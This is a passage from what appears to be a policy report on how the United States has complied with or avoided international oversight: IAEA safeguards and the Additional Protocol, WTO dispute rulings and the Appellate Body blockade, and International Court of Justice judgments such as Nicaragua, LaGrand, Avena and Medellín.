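The United States and the IAEA signed their safeguards agreement in November 1977. The Senate approved it unanimously in July 1980, and it took effect that December. Under the agreement, the United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance. The original list had more than 200, some commercial and some belonging to the Energy Department. The United States has sole control over what goes on the list. The IAEA decides on its own which of the listed facilities to safeguard, but it must avoid burdening one American company more than its domestic competitors.

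The operator of a chosen plant fills in a questionnaire about the building and how nuclear material moves through it, according to the NRC's *International Safeguards*. IAEA inspectors can visit to check the answers. The agency then divides the plant into areas where it can measure everything that goes in or out. The United States can ask for a special area around a commercially secret process, so that inspectors measure the material on either side of it without watching the process.

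The accounts work much like a shop's stock records. The United States reports all changes in a plant's inventory within 30 days of the end of each month. From time to time the operator also measures everything actually on hand. If B is the opening inventory, A the additions, R the removals and E the measured closing inventory, then

material unaccounted for = (B + A − R) − E.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 tons of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480. The books show 120 tons. If the operator finds only 119.9, 100 kilograms are unaccounted for. Some discrepancy is normal because no measurement is perfect, so the IAEA has to judge whether measurement error could explain it.

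Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements and take samples. They can also install seals and surveillance equipment. For routine inspections they give 24 hours' notice at plants and storage sites that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere, but they can make some visits unannounced. They can spend at most 50 inspector-days a year at a reactor. The United States can reject individual inspectors. The IAEA has to use the same procedures as at similar plants in states without nuclear weapons.

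A lighter arrangement, the Reporting Protocol, exists only in the United States, according to Hanks. A plant chosen under it submits design information and accounting reports but has no routine inspections. Australia and other non-nuclear states had wanted every eligible American plant to carry some of the burden. The IAEA worried that so many reports would overwhelm its staff, so it got the right to choose plants under this protocol too.

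If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the United States has broken the agreement, it can demand a remedy. Most other disputes can go to a three-member tribunal whose decisions bind both sides, and neither side can block a case by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. This is compulsory jurisdiction, but the United States has few ways to break the agreement. Safeguards in Japan check that civilian material has not gone into weapons, whereas the American agreement does not restrict how the United States uses its material. The United States can remove a plant from the list at any time, in exceptional circumstances without advance notice. It can also take material out of a safeguarded plant, even for weapons, as long as it notifies the IAEA first, so inspectors look only for unreported withdrawals.

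### From power plants to surplus weapons material

In early 1981 the IAEA chose two working power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. Until 1988 it replaced them with others about every two years. By the end of 1984 it had chosen every commercial plant making fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting alone. Hanks puts the total number of inspections between 1980 and 1993 at about 200.

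The most intrusive inspections of this period took place at a government plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, that was meant to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. Centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, so their design is secret. From August 1983, inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls without notice, but only a limited number of times. The Energy Department canceled the project in June 1985 and removed the nuclear material the next month, which ended the inspections.

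In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defense under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors visited stores of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and of plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, Rocky Flats in Colorado and Savannah River in South Carolina. A plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, held surplus American uranium and uranium the United States had removed from Kazakhstan in 1994. Between 1993 and 2009 the IAEA made about 600 inspections at these sites and at a second enrichment plant in Portsmouth, and the United States paid for them.

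These inspections went further than Johnson's offer because they covered material from the weapons program. The Clinton administration wanted to show that dismantling warheads was irreversible, but the agreement let the United States take the material back after giving notice. The inspections could only make doing so embarrassing. They also covered only material that the government had decided it did not need. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* estimates that the country still has about 361 metric tons of highly enriched uranium available for weapons.

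### What the Additional Protocol adds

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq that the IAEA's yearly visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed. In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The United States signed its version in June 1998, the Senate approved it in March 2004, and Congress passed the law to carry it out in December 2006. It took effect on January 6, 2009.

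The 1977 agreement covers nuclear material at listed plants, and the protocol adds related industry. The United States must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture of nuclear equipment, uranium and thorium mining, and relevant imports and exports, according to the NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. Companies that do this work must report it to the government even if the IAEA has not selected them for anything.

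Inspectors can then request "complementary access" under the protocol, a short-notice visit to check that a declaration is correct and complete or to resolve an inconsistency. They give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The United States was the first nuclear-weapon state to accept such visits on terms similar to those for non-nuclear states, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly report on world nuclear policy (2026). Britain and France accepted them in a limited form, and China and Russia did not accept them.

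By 2021 the IAEA had made only two of these visits in the United States, both in 2010, to a metals company in Boyertown, Pennsylvania, and a fuel plant in Lynchburg. Before the Senate voted, Richard Lugar, the chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, said in a statement released by the committee that the administration had assured it an inspection was very unlikely.

### Who decides what inspectors can see

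Lugar also told senators that the United States could block any inspection that might harm its security. Both agreements contain a national security exclusion. The protocol does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance or to related places and information. The Arms Control Association noted in 2004 that the United States has "sole discretion" over when to use the exclusion. Arms Control Today reported that Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official and later defense secretary, told the Senate that year that the government could keep activities out of its declarations and refuse inspectors "anytime, anyplace." The United States had used almost the same phrase in 1987 to describe a right to inspect that it was proposing.

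Managed access is milder than the exclusion because inspectors still enter the site. In the United States, it can protect commercial secrets and knowledge that would help someone build a bomb, as well as military information. The NRC tells plant operators that if they conceal something, they must make a reasonable effort to give inspectors the data they need in another way, which the exclusion does not require.

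Each year the American government itself screens the list of eligible facilities and removes anything of direct national security significance. The NRC chairs the committee that oversees safeguards in the United States, and the Defense, Energy, State and Commerce Departments are members. Before the protocol was ratified, the Senate required the president to certify that rules for using the national security exclusion would soon be in force. Congress went further in its findings on the protocol (*22 USC 8101*), which commit the United States to allow no inspection where the exclusion applies.

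Unlike Section 307 of the chemical weapons law, the nuclear exclusion is part of the international agreements, so using it would be lawful. It is also easier to defend, because the NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons and inspectors have no legitimate reason to enter a warhead factory. But nobody outside the government can check whether a particular refusal protects a military secret.

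### One plutonium store

In 2021 the United States had about 300 facilities on its list of those eligible for IAEA safeguards, and the IAEA had chosen 21 since 1981. Only the K-Area store at Savannah River was under routine inspection. It occupies a former reactor building and holds plutonium, according to the Savannah River Site's *K Area Complex*. The IAEA monitors it partly with remote equipment. Three commercial fuel plants and a commercial enrichment plant in New Mexico submitted nuclear material accounting reports but were not inspected.

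The IAEA still had one American storage facility under safeguards in 2024, the latest year for which Hiroshima Prefecture gives figures. It had three facilities each in Britain and France, two in China and one in Russia. It does not publish how many inspections it makes in these countries. The IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities worldwide in 2024.

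A change in American plutonium policy may affect the K-Area store. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop diluting and disposing of surplus weapons plutonium and to offer it to companies as reactor fuel. The order exempted the department's obligations to South Carolina, which require it to remove about 9.5 metric tons of plutonium from Savannah River (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025). In April 2026 the contractor at Savannah River was revising its plans for plutonium work in K-Area, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Savannah River Site Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 17* (2026). A month later the department chose five companies for talks about almost 20 metric tons of plutonium, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US to Provide Plutonium From Atomic Bombs to Fuel Nuclear Plants* (2026).

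It is unclear whether any of the plutonium under IAEA safeguards will go to these companies. If the government moves some of it to a plant that is not on the eligible list, it has to tell the IAEA beforehand, and safeguards on that plutonium then end.

### Constraint or demonstration?

American officials have mostly described the safeguards as a demonstration. The purpose stated in the 1977 agreement was to encourage other countries to join the NPT by showing that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. Congress called the Additional Protocol "completely voluntary." At the 2004 hearings, Susan Burk of the State Department defended inspections in the United States as serving a "political purpose." The agreement does badly on the first of the three tests because the United States gave up nothing it might have wanted to do with its nuclear material. The third test hardly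 applies, since the United States could always lawfully end an inconvenient inspection by taking the plant off the list.

The main reason to call the arrangement a constraint is what it required of companies. Federal regulations require a chosen plant to keep the accounts and admit the inspectors, even if its owner objects. The centrifuge inspections exposed sensitive technology to an international agency, and the protocol requires reports from firms that the IAEA may never visit. The small number of inspections is not good evidence of American obstruction, because the IAEA chooses which plants to inspect and has little reason to spend its budget checking whether a country with thousands of warheads is secretly diverting material to make more.

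That explanation is fair to the United States, but it means Johnson's offer has done little to equalize the commercial burden. In 2021 no American commercial plant was under routine inspection, while states without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on their whole civilian nuclear industry. Many of them are still dissatisfied, and in 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept the same comprehensive safeguards.

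The arrangement is therefore mostly a demonstration, with a modest burden on some companies. It did provide decades of practice in admitting international inspectors while protecting secrets. Linton Brooks (2004), then head of the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons complex, cited this experience in his *Oral Statement* supporting the protocol, and it is relevant to proposals for an international inspection agency for AI. The agreement is mixed evidence on exemptionalism. Washington kept an exemption that the NPT had given it, but narrowed that exemption because it badly wanted Japan and West Germany to join the treaty and they could refuse.

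## How the United States responded when it lost trade cases at the WTO

The nuclear safeguards agreement gave outsiders very little to rule on, but WTO rules cover tariffs, subsidies and many other policies that presidents and Congress care about. Foreign governments have brought more than 100 cases against the United States under these rules. The United States consented to such cases in advance in 1994, when it had no serious rival, although a strong version of the realist argument predicts that it would have refused. For about two decades it complied with most rulings against it, often late. Since the end of 2019 it has been able to stop any new ruling from taking effect, and it has done so several times.

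### Why Washington wanted a trade court

The United States had a practical reason to accept binding WTO rulings, even though a powerful country usually does better by negotiating than by going to court. In negotiations, it could threaten to close a market that most exporters needed, while deciding for itself that its own laws broke no rules. But the older trade system let losing governments block rulings, so the United States had relied on its own tariffs under Section 301, a provision of American law. These tariffs arguably broke trade rules too, so the target could threaten to retaliate. Sanctions approved by the WTO don't carry that risk.

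Brewster's *Rule-Based Dispute Resolution in International Trade Law* adds a domestic reason. A president who wants to end a subsidy that Congress likes can argue that foreign governments will get permission to retaliate if the subsidy stays. A trade court therefore gives the president more influence over Congress, even though it weakens the United States in its dealings with foreigners. This helps explain why presidents wanted the court, but does less to explain why Congress agreed to it.

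In 1998 the United States lost a WTO case over Japan's market for photographic film, and after that it could not lawfully threaten Japan with sanctions over the issue.

### From complaint to retaliation

A case starts when one government asks another for consultations, which must last at least 60 days unless both agree they are pointless. If the talks fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, normally three former trade diplomats or academics. The other government can block the first request for a panel but not the second. The panel hears evidence and writes a report, and either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three members to each case.

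A report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, where every WTO member has a seat, adopts it. Adoption is automatic unless every member votes to reject the report, which is unlikely because the winner would have to agree. The loser then usually gets 12 to 15 months to comply. If the winner thinks the loser's policy change is inadequate, a second panel can rule on it, and either side can appeal again.

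If the loser still has not complied, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators set a yearly limit on retaliation, roughly equal to the current harm from the violation. The loser owes nothing for earlier harm, so a government can break a rule for years and avoid any penalty by stopping just before retaliation starts. Brewster concludes that the WTO made temporary violations easier but increased the penalty for permanent ones.

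Retaliation also works poorly for small countries, because it raises prices for their own consumers and American exporters may barely notice the loss. Under the older system, the Netherlands got permission in 1952 to retaliate against American barriers to dairy imports, but it never did.

### What happened after 37 losses

Brewster and Chilton traced all 113 complaints that other governments filed against the United States through the end of 2011. They merged or dropped 23 that repeated other cases. Of the remaining 90, 35 were either still in progress or cases the United States had won on the core issue. It had settled 18 and lost 37. By early 2012 it had fully complied in 24 of the cases it lost, but not in the other 13.

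In the 24 resolved cases, the United States took an average of 1,022 days, or nearly three years, to comply after the request for consultations. In the other 13, the average was 2,254 days, or more than six years, and that counts only the time to partial compliance. The United States had done nothing in three of the 13, so for those Brewster and Chilton counted the days until August 2012.

Brewster and Chilton wanted to know which losses led to a change of policy. A president can lift some tariffs alone, and an agency can rewrite its own regulations, but if the violation is in a statute, Congress has to pass a new one. They expected Congress to be slower than the executive branch because a bill has many more ways to fail and because legislators have less contact with angry foreign governments. Some voters may also reward a legislator for defying an international court.

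Congress had to act in only seven of the 37 cases. Five of the seven were unresolved, compared with eight of the other 30. The simplest model in the study is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.01 + 1.93C,

where p is the probability that a case remains unresolved, and C is 1 if Congress has to act and 0 if it does not. This gives a probability of about 27 percent without Congress and 71 percent with it. Brewster and Chilton's simulations put the gap at 42 percentage points in this model, and at 63 points in a model with eight other variables. They also measured speed. At any given time, a case that needed Congress was about a quarter as likely to reach compliance as one that did not, and after they controlled for other factors it was only about 6 percent as likely.

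None of the other variables reliably predicted whether the United States complied, including how much it exported to the complaining country, whether that country was a democracy, and how much the affected industry gave to political campaigns. The United States was slower to comply when a military ally had complained. The study does not support the argument in Brewster's earlier essay that Washington would concede more to the European Union than to Thailand because the EU could retaliate harder. But exports are only a rough measure of the retaliation a country can threaten, and the study could not rule out that foreign pressure raised compliance equally in all the cases.

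The sample is very small for a model with nine variables. In the simplest model, if Congress had resolved one more of its seven cases, the gap would no longer be statistically significant (p would rise from 0.04 to about 0.13). This is a real concern because one of the five unresolved cases involved a law that Congress had repealed in 2006. The result on speed is more robust, since it holds when Brewster and Chilton add 11 settled cases and when they count only the time after the final ruling.

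The WTO's compulsory jurisdiction reduces the selection effect, but some bias remains because diplomats settle many easy disputes before anyone files a complaint, and poor countries may be afraid to sue the United States. Even so, the United States complied fully in about two thirds of the cases it lost, which is good evidence under the third test because each ruling went against a policy that the American government had chosen and defended in court.

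### When retaliation worked

| American policy | First complaint | Who ended or could end it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax breaks for exporters | 1997 | Congress | Repealed 2004; last benefits ended 2006 |
| Free use of broadcast music in bars and shops | 1999 | Congress | One payment in 2003; law unchanged |
| Byrd Amendment | 2000 | Congress | Repealed 2006; some payouts continued |
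| Steel safeguards | 2002 | President | Lifted 2003 |
| Cotton subsidies | 2002 | Congress | Payments to Brazil; settled 2014 |
| Ban on foreign online betting | 2003 | Congress | No change |
| Origin labels on beef and pork | 2008 | Congress | Repealed 2015 |

In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. They were safeguards, temporary tariffs that WTO rules allow when a surge of imports hurts an industry, and Bush meant them to last three years. Eight WTO members complained and won. The European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed in the 2004 election. He lifted the tariffs on December 4, 2003, six days before the WTO formally adopted the ruling. American companies that bought steel had also complained about higher prices, so the threat of retaliation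 was probably not his only reason. The tariffs had lasted 21 months, and the United States faced no penalty for them.

The United States took much longer to repeal its tax breaks for exporters. The EU complained in 1997 and won, and in 2000 Congress replaced the law with another that the WTO also found illegal. In 2002 arbitrators authorized about $4 billion a year in retaliation. The EU waited until March 2004 to impose tariffs, which started at 5 percent and rose by one percentage point every month. Congress repealed the tax breaks that October, but the same law gave manufacturers a new deduction and let some companies keep the old benefits for a while. Congress ended the last of those benefits in May 2006, eight and a half years after the first complaint.

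The Byrd Amendment, named after Senator Robert Byrd, gave American companies the money from import duties they had requested to offset foreign subsidies and dumping, which is selling abroad below the home price. A company could therefore raise its competitors' costs and collect the proceeds. Arbitrators authorized eight WTO members to retaliate in 2004, and Canada and the EU began retaliating in May 2005. Congress repealed the law in February 2006 but kept paying out duties on goods imported before October 2007, so the case still counted as unresolved.

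Congress could move quickly after a loss, as it did over meat labels. A 2008 law required stores to label beef and pork with the countries where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico complained that American packers would stop buying their cattle and pigs rather than keep them separate. After the United States lost in 2012, the Agriculture Department made the labels more detailed, but the United States lost again in 2015. On December 7 that year, arbitrators authorized about $1 billion a year in retaliation. Eleven days later, before Canada or Mexico had raised a tariff, a law repealing the labels for beef and pork took effect.

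In these three cases, Congress gave way after retaliation had begun or after arbitrators had set the amount allowed. Brewster and Chilton suggest that legislators respond more to costs to their own voters than to the opinion of foreign governments. They could not show this well statistically, because arbitrators had set an amount in only a few of the 37 cases.

### When payment replaced compliance

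Brazil complained about American cotton subsidies in 2002 and won. By 2010 it had permission to retaliate against American goods and to suspend some protection for American patents and copyrights. It announced $829 million of retaliation for that year. The United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers, and Brazil agreed to delay retaliating. American officials could truthfully tell the Brazilians that Congress was unlikely to touch cotton subsidies before the next farm bill, which it passes about every five years. Brewster and Chilton point out that Congress's reluctance gave the president's negotiators an advantage. It may also be a disadvantage, because other countries have less reason to make concessions in return for an American promise that only Congress can keep. The two countries settled for good in 2014, when the United States paid another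 $300 million.

The music case cost far less. The United States had let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. After losing, it made a $3.3 million payment for three years into a fund for European musicians in 2003. It did not change the law, and in July the EU (2026) was still asking for the case to be resolved as soon as possible.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 80,000 people at the time, won the main point of its case against the United States but got neither a change in the law nor payment. It licensed online casinos, and in 2003 it complained that American laws shut them out even though the United States had promised to open its market to foreign betting services. In the dispute over retaliation, the United States put Antigua's annual loss at $3.3 million and Antigua put it at $3.443 billion. In 2007 the arbitrators settled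 on $21 million a year. They let Antigua retaliate by suspending protection for American intellectual property, since tariffs on American imports would mostly have hurt Antigua's own people. Antigua has apparently never done this. The United States also moved to withdraw its promise on betting services and offered other trading partners compensation.

The United States continued the subsidies while it paid Brazil, so the cotton payments are hard to call compliance. But they made the violation expensive, which the WTO could not do in Antigua's case.

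Some cases that the United States lost have stayed on the WTO's agenda for years. In *Statements by the United States* (2025), the Office of the United States Trade Representative told the WTO that the country had still carried out only part of a ruling on Japanese steel. Japan filed that complaint in 1999, and the December 2025 status report was addendum number 266.

### How Washington disabled the Appellate Body

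WTO members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. On December 11, 2019, the Appellate Body was down to one judge, and it needs three to hear a case. The EU (2026) says guaranteed binding dispute settlement at the WTO ended that day. The Biden administration continued the block. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) accurately describes the American concerns as lasting across administrations.

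American officials accuse the WTO's appeals judges of inventing obligations that governments never accepted, treating their own past rulings as precedent and missing the 90-day limit for appeals. Much of the anger came from cases about "zeroing," a way of calculating dumping. Suppose a foreign company sells steel bars for $100 each at home and sells two in the United States, one for $80 and one for $120. Its average U.S. price is also $100, so on average it is not dumping. Under zeroing, the Commerce Department counted the first sale as $20 of dumping and the second as zero rather than minus $20. It therefore found $20 of dumping on $200 of sales and could charge a 10 percent duty.

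The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, and in February 2012 the United States reached deals with the EU and Japan to end their disputes over it. The American legal argument had some merit, because the WTO agreement on dumping did not clearly ban zeroing and required panels to accept a government's interpretation if it was one of several permissible ones. But that argument concerned how judges should read one agreement, while the United States' blocking of all appointments to the Appellate Body took appeals away from every member in every kind of case.

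More importantly for compliance, the blockade also gives the losing country back the veto that Washington had worked to abolish. The WTO cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body with no judges, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void," stays pending indefinitely.

Other governments also appeal to the WTO's non-functional Appellate Body. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia both appealed a report on European steel duties, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). The EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to join an alternative arrangement in which members agree to send appeals to arbitration. The United States has not joined that arrangement.

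### Tariffs in the name of national security

In 2018 President Trump, citing national security, put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, including imports from several NATO allies. WTO rules let a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations." The United States argues that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, so no panel can review that decision.

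In December 2022, WTO panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, finding that the United States had not faced an emergency in international relations that would justify its steel and aluminum tariffs. The Biden administration rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs because of them. The next month it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals, so the rulings could not become binding.

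The phrase "it considers" supports some deference, but the list of circumstances would mean very little if each government could decide alone that one of them existed. On the American reading, the national security exception covers whatever a government wants it to cover. In *Into the Void* (2026), Vahini Naidu, a trade analyst at the South Centre, warns that an American proposal to make the exception fully self-judging would mainly help powerful countries, since weaker ones could not get away with using it so freely. The South Centre is an organization of developing countries, which have an obvious interest in the question, but her point about power is sound, because the United States kept its tariffs for years after most of its trading partners had called them illegal.

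### The clean energy ruling of 2026

The Inflation Reduction Act, which Joe Biden signed in 2022, gave tax credits to renewable energy projects, with a bonus for using American materials. To earn the bonus, a project had to use only American steel and iron for certain parts, and at least 40 percent of its manufactured components had to be American. That share rises to 55 percent for most projects. China complained to the WTO in March 2024. It also challenged a credit for electric cars, but dropped that part after Congress ended the credit in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the complaint.

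The United States did not dispute that the bonus broke the rules against favoring domestic goods. Its only defense was the exception for measures that protect public morals. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2025) argued that the case was fundamentally about fairness and the American right to respond when China uses unfair competition to dominate important industries.

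On January 30, 2026, the panel rejected this defense. It found that Biden's officials and senators had talked about the law in terms of energy security, supply chains and manufacturing jobs, not morals. The design of the bonus did not fit a moral purpose either, because projects built with foreign steel still got the basic credit. The rule on manufactured components allowed some Chinese parts, while the rule on steel excluded steel from Canada and Japan, countries the United States did not accuse of acting immorally.

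Naidu cites the researcher Todd Tucker, who thought the Trump administration could have made a better case by arguing that the law conserved natural resources or protected life and health. The administration would then have had to defend a climate policy it was dismantling. USTR (2026) responded to the ruling by calling WTO rules inadequate to deal with Chinese overcapacity. That may be a good reason to change the rules, but it does not show that the panel misapplied them.

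The panel recommended withdrawing the bonus by October 1, 2026, which it called "a reasonable deadline," as quoted in ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed on February 24 and, Kanth reports, blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time at the same meeting. The appeal kept the WTO from adopting the report, so the October deadline never became binding and China could not seek permission to retaliate. There is no sign that the United States withdrew the bonus by then. A 2025 law had already started to phase out the underlying credits for wind and solar power, so the bonus may mostly disappear anyway, but that would not be compliance with the ruling.

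Naidu describes the United States as giving prohibited subsidies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This somewhat overstates the violation, because the estimates she cites cover all the law's energy credits, and the panel did not rule on most of them. Under the third test, the case still counts heavily against the United States, which admitted the violation, lost on its only defense, and then avoided both compliance and retaliation by filing an appeal that nobody could hear.

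### Tariffs without a ruling

By November 24, 2026, the United States had blocked appointments to the Appellate Body 102 times, although 132 members supported the proposal to make them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States said it had found 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body exceeding its powers, and that judges should not return to work while members were still discussing reform. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress on WTO reform after several weeks of meetings in September and early October.

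At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to rule on duties the United States had imposed under Section 301. The United States had added duties of 25 percent on most Brazilian goods after one investigation, and of 12.5 percent after another that concerned forced labor. It had agreed in 1994 not to impose such sanctions without WTO approval. The United States blocked Brazil's request. It cannot block a second request, but if it loses the case, it can again appeal to the Appellate Body, which is unable to hear appeals, and so leave the dispute unresolved.

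## Obeying and defying the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, has 15 judges in The Hague and hears disputes between governments on almost any subject. Unlike the WTO, it cannot authorize the winner to retaliate. The United States kept to a sea boundary that the Court drew in 1984, rejected a 1986 ruling on its war against Nicaragua, and later failed to stop Texas from executing six Mexicans whose cases the Court had told American courts to review. Since 1985, the United States has also left several of the arrangements that let other countries sue it at the Court.

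### How a case reaches the Court

A government can consent to the Court's jurisdiction in three ways. Under a special agreement, two governments jointly submit a dispute they already have, so each knows what it might lose. A treaty clause can let any party sue another over that treaty, including in disputes nobody foresaw at signing. A government can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in general, over any legal dispute with another country that has done the same. The Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2026) puts the number of countries with a general acceptance at 75, after Iceland joined in February 2026. Britain is the only permanent Security Council member among them.

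The United States accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946 but excluded disputes about its domestic affairs "as determined by the United States of America," which let it decide which cases the exclusion covered. It ended this acceptance in 1986, so most suits against it now depend on treaty clauses, and it has exemptions from some of those too. When it ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it added a condition that no country could sue it at the Court under that treaty without its consent in each case. On March 12, 2026, it nonetheless filed to intervene in South Africa's genocide case against Israel to argue about what the treaty means.

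Members of the United Nations promise in its charter to comply with the Court's judgments. If a losing government does not comply, the winner can ask the Security Council to act. The Council may order measures but does not have to. As a permanent member, the United States can veto any such measure, including one against itself.

### A sea boundary and a proxy war

In the 1970s the United States and Canada both claimed parts of Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground east of Cape Cod that might also have held oil. In 1979 they signed an agreement to let five of the Court's judges draw the boundary. The two countries set where the line had to start and roughly where it had to end, and they left a small island near Maine, which both still claim, out of the case. They also had a second agreement ready to go to arbitration if the Court did not form the panel they wanted.

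On October 12, 1984, the panel gave Canada about a sixth of Georges Bank, including valuable scallop grounds, and gave the United States the rest. The United States had claimed the whole bank and Canada nearly half. Both governments have respected the boundary since, although New England fishermen lost waters they had long used, even with most of the bank going to the United States.

The Reagan administration was arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA had arranged for mines to be laid in Nicaraguan harbors. On April 6, 1984, the United States announced that its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American countries. Nicaragua sued three days later. In November the Court held that it could hear the case, partly because the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice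 before ending its acceptance.

In January 1985 the United States stopped taking part in Nicaragua's case against it, and in October it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Its objection to jurisdiction in the case had some merit, because Nicaragua had never properly completed its own acceptance. But the Court's statute, which the United States had agreed to, lets the judges settle disputes about their own jurisdiction.

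In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the contras, mining Nicaragua's harbors and attacking its ports and oil installations. The United States had argued that it was helping to defend El Salvador against rebels armed by Nicaragua. The majority replied that sending weapons to rebels was not an armed attack, so it did not justify force in response. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented on most points but agreed that the United States should have warned ships about the mines.

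The Court told the United States to stop and to pay compensation. The administration rejected the judgment, and that October a law giving the contras another $100 million took effect. Later that month, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Eleven of the 15 members voted for the resolution and three abstained. In 1991, before the Court had set the amount of compensation, a new Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the case.

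### The right to contact a consulate

The next defeats concerned the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a 1963 treaty that protects people arrested abroad. The American Society of International Law explains in *Consular Notification and the Death Penalty* that police must tell a detained foreigner without delay that he has the right to contact his consulate, and must notify the consulate if he asks. Consular officials can then visit him and arrange a lawyer. The treaty, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Treaties 2*, lets each country apply its own procedures as long as they give "full effect" to the purposes of these rights.

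A separate protocol gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the convention. The United States was the first country to use the protocol, when it sued Iran in 1979 for holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The United States won the next year, but Iran ignored the judgment.

Germany used the same protocol against the United States on behalf of Karl and Walter LaGrand, German brothers who killed a man during an attempted bank robbery in Arizona in 1982. Arizona sentenced them to death without telling them of their consular rights, and German consular officials learned of the case only in 1992. By then an American rule called procedural default blocked the brothers' claim. The rule generally stops a prisoner from raising an argument in federal court that he did not raise in state court. The LaGrands had not raised this one because nobody had told them about the right.

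Arizona executed Karl LaGrand, a German citizen, in February 1999. A week later Germany sued, and the next day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep his brother Walter alive until it could decide the case. The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and Arizona executed Walter that evening. Virginia had executed a Paraguayan in 1998 despite a similar order.

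In June 2001 the Court ruled for Germany and held for the first time that its interim orders are binding. If an American court again imposed a severe penalty on a German whose consular rights the police had violated, the United States would have to provide "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence. That means a hearing on whether the violation harmed the defense, not necessarily a new trial or a lighter sentence. The United States had already apologized to Germany for the failure to notify, and the State Department expanded its training for local police, but the procedural default rule did not change.

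Mexico sued in January 2003 over 54 of its citizens on death row in the United States, a number it later reduced to 52. In *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals (Mexico v. United States of America)* (2004), the International Court of Justice found violations in 51 of the cases. It held that informing the men "without delay" did not have to mean immediately upon arrest, but that the American authorities had informed them too late or not at all. In 34 cases, the United States had also kept Mexico from arranging a lawyer in time.

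Mexico wanted the Court to annul the convictions and sentences. The Court ordered only review and reconsideration, by means the United States could choose, but it required courts to conduct the review because asking a governor for clemency was not enough by itself. It found no evidence of a "regular and continuing" pattern of violations, and it accepted American training efforts as a sufficient promise to do better.

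### Oklahoma and Texas

Oklahoma had scheduled the execution of one of the 51 men, Osvaldo Torres, for May 2004. The Supreme Court had refused in November 2003 to hear his appeal based on the consular treaty, according to Prison Legal News' *World Court Rules Against US for Consular Notification Failures*. Six weeks after the Avena ruling, Oklahoma's highest criminal court stopped the execution and ordered a hearing on whether the violation had harmed him. The same day, Governor Brad Henry reduced Torres's sentence to life in prison without parole, citing the treaty and the ruling. The State Department had asked Henry to take the treaty into account, but the federal government had not ordered Oklahoma to act.

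On February 28, 2005, President George W. Bush said in a memorandum that the United States would comply with the Avena ruling by having state courts give effect to it for the 51 men. A week later, his administration withdrew the country from the protocol that had let Germany and Mexico sue. The United States still had to respect consular rights, but other countries could no longer use the protocol to sue it in the Court for violations.

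José Medellín, who had taken part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993, asked the Texas courts for the review that Bush had promised. They refused, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas* in March 2008. All nine justices accepted that the United States had an international obligation to comply with the International Court's ruling. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that this did not make the ruling enforceable in American courts. He read the UN charter's statement that each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's judgments as a promise of future action by governments. The charter also sends complaints about noncompliance to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts took the veto as a sign that the president and the Senate had always regarded noncompliance as an option,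 and automatic enforcement by judges would have removed that option.

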